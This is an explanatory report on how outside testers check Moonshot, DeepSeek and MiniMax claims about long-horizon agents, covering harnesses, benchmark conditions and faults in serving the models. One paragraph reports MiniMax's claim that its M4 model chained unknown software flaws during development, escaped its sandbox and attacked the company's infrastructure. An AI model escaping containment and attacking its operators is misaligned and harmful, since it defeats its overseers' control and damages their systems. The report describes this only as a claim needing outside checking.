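# Independent testing of long-horizon agent claims made for Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax models

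## Open thinking models and the organisations that test them

Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax are Chinese companies that build large language models. They publish the weights (the trained parameters) of most of these models, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Since late 2025 they have promoted their models heavily as agents, programs that work through a long job on their own, such as finding a bug in a large codebase. They have also claimed that these agents come close to the best closed models, which are available only through their owners' services. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, its own benchmark figures showed the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*. MiniMax, by contrast, admits that its newest model, M4, lags well behind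 the best models outside China, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

A company that reports its own scores also chooses the benchmarks, the settings and the rivals for comparison, so a handful of outside organisations run their own tests. Their results also matter to people who aren't choosing a model. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes a debate in Washington over whether American companies can risk slowing AI development, which depends heavily on how far behind the Chinese models are.

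### How an agent works, and why long tasks are hard

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The model writes a few lines of reasoning, then issues a tool call, a structured request to search the files for the payment code. A program around the model runs the search and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model can read at that moment. The model reads that the code retries a payment after a timeout, and reasons that the first attempt may already have gone through. It edits the file, runs the shop's tests, reads the outcome and, if a test fails, tries again. This repeated cycle of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result is called the agent loop.

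The harness, or scaffold, is the program that runs the model's tools and controls when the run stops. Testers choose the harness, and their choice can change the score, so any agent score measures the model and harness together. The research organisation METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks to find a suitable harness before it starts the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

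A thinking model is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers or acts. With interleaved thinking, the model also reasons between tool calls, and the harness keeps the earlier reasoning in the context. Without that earlier reasoning, a model at step 40 has a record of what it did at step 12 but not of why. DeepSeek's models have combined thinking with tool use since V3.2, which DeepSeek (2026) describes as the first model to build thinking into tool use. Kimi K2.6 has a "preserve thinking" mode.

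This reasoning uses tokens, and testers set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Models use up this budget at very different rates. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking needed 140 million tokens to complete the company's set of benchmarks, about twice as many as GPT-5. A budget that is ample for one model can stop another halfway through a task, so METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

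Long tasks are hard because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and each of *n* steps depends on the ones before, it finishes the task with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean article on Chinese agents, gives a 20-step example in which an agent with a 15% error rate per step succeeds in under 4% of attempts, and one with a 5% error rate succeeds in 36%.

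By the same formula, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, the length is about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage, so a small difference between two models on short tasks can become a large one on long tasks. By this measure, Moonshot AI was claiming a lot when it advertised 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls for K2 Thinking. If each call were a dependent step with a 1% chance of a fatal error, an agent would get through 300 of them about 5% of the time.

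Agents can do better than this by noticing and fixing their mistakes. In the online shop example, a failing test shows that the edit was wrong, and the model can try another. If an agent catches and repairs four out of five errors, a 1% error rate per step falls to an effective 0.2%. It then completes 100 steps about 82% of the time and 300 steps about 55% of the time. For long tasks, the ability to recover from errors may matter as much as accuracy on each step.

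The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success. If that were true, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. But when METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a skilled human between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks contain a step that a given model cannot do, however many times it tries.

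A long-horizon task has many dependent steps, and a large amount of work alone doesn't make a task long-horizon. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which it would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times because many people could split the work between them.

### The models and their release dates

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with its code and training data. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* draws this distinction, which much of the press ignores. Open weights are especially useful to testers because a downloaded copy stays the same, while the model behind a company's service may change. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for V4 Pro to a different model, V4.1 Flash,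 until V4.1 Pro was ready. Under that arrangement, anyone who tested "V4 Pro" through DeepSeek's service was testing V4.1 Flash, while a lab with the April weights on its own machines still had the original.

These are the main models, with the dates on which they became available:

- Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI released it on 6 November 2025, the date that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gives, and put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.
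- Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. K2.6 arrived in April 2026 with its weights. K2.5 came between it and K2 Thinking.
- Kimi K3. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) dates the release to 16 July 2026. The weights followed on 27 July, by Willison's account.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot offered it through its service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.
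- DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2, both open-weight. V3.1 was out by September 2025. V3.2 followed in December, after an experimental version, V3.2-Exp.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro. A preview came out in April 2026 and a revision, V4 Pro 0813, in August. Willison found the weights of both on Hugging Face.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek released it on 10 September 2026. The weights carry the permissive MIT licence, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. A revision, 1017, followed in October.
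- MiniMax M2. The model was new, and its weights public, when Artificial Analysis compared it with K2 Thinking on 7 November 2025. M2.5 and M2.7 came between it and M3.
- MiniMax M3. The weights came out on 15 June 2026, according to DoNews' *MiniMax正式开源428B多模态旗舰模型M3* (2026), an automatically generated news item.
- MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax released the weights on 23 October 2026, as TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) records.
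- MiniMax M4. MiniMax unveiled it on 3 December 2026 and hoped to publish the weights within a few weeks.

DeepSeek V4.1 Pro is missing from the list because the evidence for it is thin. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a user-uploaded article on 凤凰网, reported on 8 November that DeepSeek had begun limited testing. It relied on one software developer's private set of 50 tasks. The model served as V4 Pro passed 32 of them, up from 24 for V4 Pro 0813. But DeepSeek had already said that it was sending V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, so the higher score doesn't establish which model answered.

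### Who does the testing

Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking company that ranks models on ability, speed and price. Its best-known product, the Intelligence Index, averages a set of benchmarks into one score. In November 2025 the index used ten benchmarks, most of which tested knowledge, reasoning or short pieces of code. Only two, Terminal-Bench Hard and 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, ran the model in an agent loop, so a high index score is weak evidence of ability on long tasks. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate Agentic Index. Intelligence Index scores from different periods aren't comparable, because the tests have become harder. K2 Thinking scored 67 in November 2025, while K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October 2026, when only one model scored higher.

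Artificial Analysis scores some models very early. Willison quoted its score for K3.1 Pro on the day the model reached Moonshot's service, twelve days before anyone could download the weights. That suggests Artificial Analysis had early access, which would need Moonshot's cooperation. The firm may also sell to the AI companies it ranks. It doesn't disclose its funders or customers in its write-up of K2 Thinking, so it is unclear from the write-up whether Moonshot is one of them.

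METR is a non-profit research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, counted in the time a skilled human would need. It uses more than a hundred tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some are private, so developers cannot train on them. To test an open-weight model without exposing the private tasks, METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and agrees to retain none of the data. An evaluation involves about a thousand runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and it gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI. This priority affects which models are measured more than it affects the results.

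Of these testers, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the most obvious stake in the results. It is part of NIST, the US standards agency, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the department's job includes promoting American technology. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main government contact for testing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

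This is a reason to examine CAISI's choices, especially which American model it compares with a Chinese one, but it isn't enough to dismiss the scores. CAISI uses public benchmarks that others can rerun, alongside private ones built with universities and other federal agencies, and some of its findings are awkward for Lutnick's message. In September 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But when it tested V4 Pro the following April, it found the DeepSeek model more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most price-competitive American reference, on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

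The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Kimi K3 together with CAISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the published findings, which concern offensive cyber tasks and the model's safeguards. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported the results on 24 July, three days before the weights were released, so the institutes must have accessed the model by some route other than the public download. British involvement makes the work less purely American, but the joint test should count as one confirmation rather than two.

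Epoch AI is a research institute whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Epoch has no row in the table below because the index partly uses other organisations' scores, so a model's place on it doesn't show that Epoch ran the tests. A dash means that no published result was found for that organisation and model.

| Tester | Moonshot AI | DeepSeek | MiniMax |
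|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | K2 Thinking, K2.6, K3, K3.1 Pro | V3.2-Exp, V4 Flash 0731, V4 Pro 0813, V4.1 Flash 1017 | M2, M3, M3.1 Flash |
| METR (to 8 May 2026) | K2 Thinking | R1, V3 | – |
| CAISI | K2 Thinking; K3 with UK AISI | R1, R1-0528, V3.1, V4 Pro | – |
| UK AISI | K3 with CAISI | – | – |

Coverage is thinner than the number of organisations suggests. METR's DeepSeek entries predate V3.1, so its log has no time horizon for any of the DeepSeek models listed above. Artificial Analysis is the only tester in the table with results for MiniMax, including a score for M3.1 Flash that ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza una IA más rápida y barata* (2026) cites. In July, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page study of another Chinese developer's model, so the gap in MiniMax results isn't due to CAISI looking only at the two more famous companies.

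MiniMax has made a claim about M4 that needs outside checking more than any benchmark score does. Mediasat reports the company as saying that, during development, the model chained together several unknown software flaws, escaped its sealed environment and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax has since reduced the public version's cybersecurity abilities and says that it will publish the weights after internal and third-party safety reviews.

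## What the developers claimed, and under what conditions

MiniMax's account of M4's escape describes a single run. Launch posts contain many showcases like it, along with benchmark scores and sometimes a count of the steps an agent can take. Each type of claim needs a different test. Most of the conditions for the scores are in the footnotes, and some change a result by more than the gap between rival models.

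### Kimi K2 Thinking

The best-known step count comes from Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, which says the model can make "up to 200 – 300 sequential tool calls without human interference". On the model's download page, Moonshot says earlier models degrade after 30 to 50 steps. The 200–300 figure is a maximum, and Moonshot doesn't say how many runs reached it or how many of those ended in a correct answer. Its one worked example with a count, a PhD-level mathematics problem, took 23 rounds of reasoning and tool calls.

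Moonshot also reported scores on four benchmarks that put the model in an agent loop. An asterisk marks a rival's score that Moonshot measured itself.

| Benchmark | Task | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level questions in over 100 subjects | 44.9% | 41.7%* | 32.0%* |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 60.2% | 54.9% | 24.1% |
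| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source projects | 71.3% | 74.9% | 77.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete jobs on a command line | 47.1% | 43.8% | 51.0% |

Moonshot copied the six scores without asterisks from its rivals' announcements or from public leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, it ran K2 Thinking in its own harness, adapted from the public SWE-agent harness and given new instructions. The rivals' scores came from other set-ups. The six-point gap between K2 Thinking and Claude therefore reflects differences in both models and harnesses, and the table gives no way to separate the two.

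Moonshot took more care with Humanity's Last Exam. It used only the text questions, and reran GPT-5 on the same subset because OpenAI's 35.2% covers the full exam, including images. For Grok-4, Moonshot reported xAI's figure of 41.0%, although Moonshot's rerun gave 38.6%. It also blocked access to Hugging Face, where an agent with a web browser might find the answers. With the site open, K2 Thinking scored 51.3%. An outside tester who didn't block the site could get a higher score than Moonshot's and wrongly conclude that the claim had held up.

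Moonshot set generous step limits. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model could take up to 120 steps, with up to 48,000 reasoning tokens per step. On the search benchmarks, it could take up to 300 steps with up to 24,000 tokens each, or 7.2 million reasoning tokens in one attempt. The 300-step limit matches the top of the advertised range, so the claim may partly reflect Moonshot's cap. A run that reaches the cap without an answer has failed, even if its reasoning looked coherent.

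The footnote on context matters even more for the step count. K2 Thinking can read about 256,000 tokens at once, which is fewer than 900 per step over 300 steps, and many web pages are longer than that. When the tool results exceed the limit, Moonshot's harness hides all the earlier ones. Late in a long search, the model may therefore be working from its own notes about pages that are no longer in its context. This is a sensible way to run an agent, but it is less demanding than reasoning over 300 results at once.

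Moonshot averaged its coding scores over five runs and its scores on three of the search benchmarks over four. It doesn't state the number of runs for BrowseComp or for Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Averaging over several runs reduces the effect of luck on the score, but not the uncertainty that comes from using a small set of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score near 71% has a standard error of about two points from the choice of tasks alone.

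A separate "heavy" score of 51.0% on Humanity's Last Exam comes from running eight attempts in parallel and combining them into one answer. This added six points but took at least eight times the work. Moonshot compares the score with GPT-5 Pro's 42.0%, which is fairer than comparing it with a single attempt by GPT-5, but the comparison doesn't show that the two systems used similar amounts of computing. Moonshot also warns that its consumer chat service uses fewer tools and steps, so people who test the model there may not reproduce these results.

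### Kimi K3

Moonshot published far more results for K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks at the July launch: 12 for agents, 12 for vision, 8 for coding and 3 for reasoning and knowledge. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* puts K3 first on about seven.

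Although K3 beat Sol on a majority of the tests, Moonshot didn't claim an overall lead. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* concedes that K3 still trails both Sol and Fable 5. That is the better reading, because a count of wins depends on which tests are on the list. More than two-thirds of the 35 covered vision or agents. These kinds of test were missing, by scaling01's account:

- long-context tests, which check whether a model can use very long inputs
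- cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other safety-relevant tests
- serious mathematics
- pure reasoning, with little dependence on knowledge
- efficiency, meaning how many tokens the model needs to reach its score

Moonshot later filled one of these gaps. *Kimi K3*, the model card released with the weights, lists 45 benchmarks, including a long-context test on which K3 scored 74.7% and Sol 73.7%. The card also mentions cybersecurity tasks within Moonshot's own coding benchmark, but gives no separate score for them. Outside testers found K3 well behind in both cybersecurity and mathematics.

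All of K3's results used maximum reasoning effort, which lets the model write much more before it answers and can raise scores considerably. DeepSeek reports that raising V4.1 Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 82.4% to 90.6%, using about two and a half times as many output tokens. DeepSeek lists K3 at 88.3%, Sol at 88.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 89.1% on the same benchmark, so V4.1 Flash ranks last of the four at effort 25 and first at effort 100.

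Moonshot used three harnesses for most of its coding tests: its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The Decoder points out that this means the models weren't tested under identical conditions. The choice of harness seems to have made little difference to K3's scores. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in the plain harness of the official leaderboard. On Moonshot's in-house Kimi Code Bench, it scored slightly higher in Claude Code (73.7%) than in Kimi Code (72.9%). For Terminal-Bench, Moonshot reported each rival's best score from any harness.

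The rivals' safeguards are a bigger problem for these comparisons. Moonshot tested Fable 5 "with fallback", which means a less capable model takes over when the safeguards stop a request. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, and Moonshot acknowledges that it may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3 scored 42.0% and Fable 5 scored 35.0%. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, K3 led Fable 5 by 28.3% to 25.7%, but the public leaderboard marks 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded. Neither result is good evidence that K3 is the more capable model.

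The same doubt applies to Sol's score on Kimi Code Bench, where K3 led by 72.9% to 64.8%. OpenAI's cybersecurity guard blocked Sol on 10 of the 80 tasks. If Moonshot scored those as failures, the refusals could have lowered Sol's score by up to 12.5 points, more than K3's 8.1-point lead. Someone choosing a model to buy may well want to count refusals, since they would run into them too, but an estimate of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones should not count them, because Sol still has the ability that the guard blocked.

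Moonshot ran its own version of the SWE-Marathon tasks, recalibrated for the H20, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. That version is dated 9 July, before the benchmark's final release. An outsider who runs the final version on other hardware will therefore be running a slightly different test.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax

DeepSeek limited its V4 coding and search agents to 500 steps, which is a harness setting, not a claim about how far the model can go. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, reports that V4 Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 83.4% on BrowseComp, 48.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 67.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude Opus 4.6 is within half a point of V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp, and five points ahead on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.4 leads Terminal-Bench with 75.1%. DeepSeek concludes that open models still lag behind closed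 ones as coding agents.

DeepSeek ran the coding tests in a private harness with only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It warns that V4's thinking may not carry over properly in harnesses such as Terminus, which pass tool results to the model as user messages. Moonshot and MiniMax used Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench, so an outsider who chose it for V4 to match their setup could be testing the model without some of its earlier thinking.

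Some cells in DeepSeek's comparison are empty because the developers' services for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, were too busy to respond. DeepSeek dropped GPT-5.4 from the long-context tests for a similar reason. A count of wins across such a table should exclude the empty cells.

DeepSeek also built a coding test from its engineers' work. It collected about 200 tasks and kept 30. V4 Pro passed 67% and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, which DeepSeek describes as approaching Opus's level. The difference is one task out of 30, so V4 Pro could be better than Opus 4.5 or a good deal worse.

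MiniMax's most quoted score is M2.5's 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* repeats this figure without remeasuring it. MiniMax also tested M2.5 in two harnesses unfamiliar to the model, and it scored 79.7% in Droid and 76.1% in OpenCode. A chart that Willison describes, from a ranking in which every model gets only a command line, puts M2.5 no higher than 75.8%. The harness alone seems to change the score by about four points here, far more than it did for K3 on DeepSWE.

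Checking the figure would be expensive because one pass through the 500 tasks takes about 1.76 billion tokens, based on the 3.52 million tokens per task that M2.5 used according to mlabonne (2026). Averaging over several runs would multiply that total by the number of runs.

MiniMax switched benchmarks for M2.7, and the main table in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) omits SWE-bench Verified. M2.7 scored 56.2% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, one point behind Opus 4.6, and 57.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%. MiniMax tested its own model on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench and says it copied some rivals' scores. The scores for Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini are identical to those in DeepSeek's table, which suggests that both companies took them from the same announcements. If those scores come from the uncorrected version, M2.7 had an easier test. DeepSeek's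 V4 Pro gained about four points on the corrected tasks, so M2.7 may be further behind these rivals than the table shows.

MiniMax and Moonshot both report scores on PostTrainBench, which asks an agent to train small models without help, but they didn't use identical tests. MiniMax used only the five exercises that don't need another AI model as judge, and reports 0.37 for M3 and 0.39 for GPT-5.5. Moonshot's card lists 36.6 for K3 and 28.4 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 score comes from the benchmark's official results. On the same scale, M3 and K3 have about the same score, but M3 was slightly behind GPT-5.5 in MiniMax's test and K3 was well ahead of it in Moonshot's.

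BrowseComp scores also depend on what the harness does when the context fills up. MiniMax's harness for M3 discards all history once a run passes 64,000 tokens. For M2.7 the threshold was 30% of the maximum context, and DeepSeek also uses a discard-all method. Moonshot is unusual in reporting K3's score both with and without context management. K3 scored 91.2% with a harness that condenses the history at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% with no context management, so the method made little difference. For the other models, it's unclear how much discarding history contributes to the score.

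### Testing a step count or a showcase

An agent can make many tool calls and still fail completely, for example by getting stuck and repeating the same search 300 times. More steps do sometimes help. MiniMax tested M3 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. Doubling the limit from 100 steps to 200 raised M3's success rate from 68.70% to 70.06%, and M3 still failed most of the tasks it had failed at 100 steps.

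A direct test of Moonshot's claim would use tasks built from similar small units, chained so that a correct answer requires 25, 50, 100 or 300 dependent calls. The units should be similar because otherwise the longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. The tester would report the success rate at each length and run an older model to check whether it degrades after 30 to 50 steps. The tester would also have to record when the harness hides or deletes earlier results.

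The best-known outside measurements of K2 Thinking don't directly test the step-count claim. METR's time horizon comes closest, but it is based on human working time, which is only loosely related to the number of calls an agent makes. Artificial Analysis scores answers and finished tasks. A good result from either would still make the claim more believable.

Showcases are often longer and more impressive. MiniMax asked M3 to speed up code that multiplies matrices on Nvidia chips. Over about 24 hours, the model made 1,959 tool calls and 147 submissions, and raised the code's speed from 7.6% to 71.3% of the chip's peak. The 145th submission was the best. According to MiniMax, most other models stopped within 30 submissions.

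This run is real evidence of persistence, because many agents stop too early. But the task was more forgiving than much long work. A script scored every submission and M3 could keep the best, so a bad attempt wasted only time and errors didn't compound. MiniMax also describes one run without saying how many it tried. In another showcase, M3 worked for almost 12 hours to reproduce the main experiments of a research paper, and MiniMax itself judged whether it succeeded.

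Moonshot's equivalent for K3 is closer to an experiment. Moonshot gave several models the same four chip-programming tasks, identical sandboxes and up to 24 hours each, and found K3 competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of Sol. However, a third party ran Fable 5, possibly with fallbacks. Moonshot also chose the tasks, two of which involved K3's own architecture.

An outsider would test a showcase by repeating it many times on new tasks of the same kind and counting the failures. MiniMax did something like this with M2.7, which is much more informative than an account of one long run. It gave the model 22 machine learning competitions in three separate 24-hour trials. M2.7 won medals in 66.6% of them on average, compared with 75.7% for Opus 4.6.

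The table lists the main claims with what an outsider would need to check them.

| Claim | Condition | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking: 200–300 consecutive tool calls | 300-step cap on search tasks; harness hides old results when the context overflows | Chained tasks of known length, full logs and success rates at each length |
| K2 Thinking: 60.2% on BrowseComp | Up to 24,000 reasoning tokens per step; number of runs not given | Similar search tools, the same limits and the same handling of old results |
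| K2 Thinking: 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam | Text questions only; tools on; Hugging Face blocked | The same subset, block and 120-step limit |
| K2 Thinking: 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified | Private harness adapted from SWE-agent; five runs | Moonshot's harness, or one common harness for all models |
| K2 Thinking: 47.1% on Terminal-Bench | Terminus-2 harness; five runs | The same benchmark version, since later versions aren't comparable |
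| K3: 42.0% on SWE-Marathon | Maximum effort; tasks recalibrated for H20 chips; fallbacks for Fable 5 | The 9 July version, H20 chips and access to Fable 5 without fallbacks |
| K3: 72.9% on Kimi Code Bench | 80 in-house tasks; refusals by rivals | The tasks, and scores with refused tasks left out |
| V4 Pro: 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified | Private two-tool harness; 500 steps; 512,000-token context | A harness that preserves V4's reasoning between calls |
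| V4.1 Flash: 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Effort setting of 100 | The same effort setting, with token use reported |
| M2.5: 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified | 76.1–79.7% in two other harnesses | The original harness and about 1.76 billion tokens per pass |
| M3: 24 hours of unaided code optimisation | One described run; a script scores every attempt | The task files, repeated runs and a count of failures |

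## Serving the open weights so that the test is fair

To rerun a benchmark on an open-weight model, a tester needs someone to serve it, which means loading the weights onto GPUs and running software that generates text in response to requests. This software controls the numerical precision of the stored weights, how the conversation is formatted for the model and when an answer gets cut off. Two providers can therefore serve the same weights and get different scores. Moonshot and MiniMax have both blamed faulty serving for many of the disappointing results users reported.

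### Why the same weights give different scores

A provider can save memory and time by rounding a model's numerical weights, which engineers call quantisation. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. Rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token. This rarely matters in a short answer, but in a long one a single different token can change the rest of the reasoning. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”* introduces a set of tests for providers, including the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, whose long outputs expose rounding damage that short benchmarks miss. In an agent run, rounding might cause errors that look careless, such as a wrong file path, and these are hard to distinguish from the errors of a weaker model.

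Low precision isn't always a fault. V4 Pro's native format uses 4-bit weights for its expert layers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. But Raschka explains in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that some newer ways of handling long contexts are more sensitive to low precision, which is one reason MiniMax kept a conventional design for M2.

Errors in formatting can do much more damage. The model reads one string of text, so a chat template has to convert the conversation, the list of tools and the earlier results into that string. A parser then extracts any tool call from the reply. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports a test of 4,000 requests on Kimi K2 0905, an older model than K2 Thinking. The model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service, but only 218 when a developer served it with the open-source program vLLM.

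The developer found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn. The model then continued the user's text instead of replying, and requests that should have produced a tool call ended in plain text. In an agent run, this looks like an early stop.
- If an earlier message was empty, vLLM turned it into a list, and the template pasted the list's raw code into the prompt.
- The parser accepted tool-call identifiers only in Moonshot's format. If the model wrote "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", the parser crashed and threw away a usable call.

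After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls still failed, and the developer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this by blocking any token that would name an unavailable tool. It also rewrites identifiers from other systems before the model reads them. The official service's perfect record therefore depends partly on software around the model, so someone who downloads only the weights should expect more errors.

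Length limits can also stop a run early. A thinking model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it calls a tool. If the server cuts the reply off before then, the harness receives no call and may end the run. The provider DeepInfra allows K3 to write up to 1,048,576 tokens, but applies a limit of 65,536 if the user doesn't set one. Moonshot allows 98,304 tokens in its AIME test of K2.6. A short context window can make a server reject a long request or drop its oldest messages, and an agent that loses those messages may repeat work it has already done.

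Sampling settings control how the server picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature *T*, the server raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged, while 0.6 raises the more likely token's probability to about 97.5%. Moonshot tests K2 0905 at 0.6 and K2 Thinking at 1.0, so a provider that reused the older model's setting would make K2 Thinking's output less varied than Moonshot intended. At very low temperatures, an agent whose command has just failed may keep repeating it. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens.

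After the release of K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced a significant share of them to wrong sampling settings. Its service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. It also checks that each request includes the model's earlier thinking.

### What happens when the earlier reasoning is lost

That last check addresses the fault most specific to models with interleaved thinking. The server returns the model's reasoning along with a tool call, and the harness has to send both back with the next request. MiniMax (2025) explained a week after M2's launch that the reasoning often isn't sent back, because OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format doesn't support this and many applications leave the reasoning out even when they use Anthropic's format, which does. The run continues without an error message, so a tester may not notice.

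MiniMax published its own scores for M2, both with the earlier reasoning kept and with it dropped. Its post doesn't give the number of runs.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 𝜏²-Bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

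The first two differences are large enough to change a model's ranking. K2 Thinking's reported lead over GPT-5 on BrowseComp, for example, was only 5.3 points. The difference on SWE-bench Verified is small enough to be due to chance. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, by contrast, describes the effect as particularly large for deep search and software engineering, though its comparison may have used a later model. The effect on SWE-bench may be small because the edited files and test results record much of an agent's progress, while a search agent keeps more of it in its reasoning.

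MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* attributes much of the criticism of M2's performance to the loss of the model's earlier reasoning. MiniMax has an interest in this explanation because it recommends its own service as the remedy. But the mechanism it describes is sound, and anyone can test it by running the same tasks with and without the earlier reasoning. It would be useful for an outside evaluator to do this for K3 or V4 Pro, since M2's figures may not apply to them.

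### How much providers differ

Moonshot built the K2 Vendor Verifier to compare other companies' Kimi services with its own. The tool sends each provider the same conversations and tool definitions and evaluates the responses on two measures, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls with correctly formed arguments. Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's.

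Trigger similarity is an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the provider's tool calls that occur where the official service also made one, and *R* is the share of the official service's calls that the provider matches. Because sampling is random, even the official service scores only about 76% when Moonshot runs it again, and Moonshot accepts any score above 73%. The measure is therefore useful for finding broken services but insensitive to small differences.

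Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025, nine days after the model's release. These are some of them:

| Provider | Tool calls attempted | Correctly formed |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% |
| Novita | 1,778 | 96.46% |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 85.76% |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.63% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.05% |

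Chutes attempted almost twice as many calls as Moonshot's own service, and Moonshot AI reports a trigger similarity of 68.10% for Chutes. Novita was also just below the threshold, at 72.22%. At Chutes' error rate, an agent making 300 calls would send about 51 malformed ones. These errors needn't ruin the run, because a good harness returns an error message and lets the model try again, but each retry uses tokens and steps.

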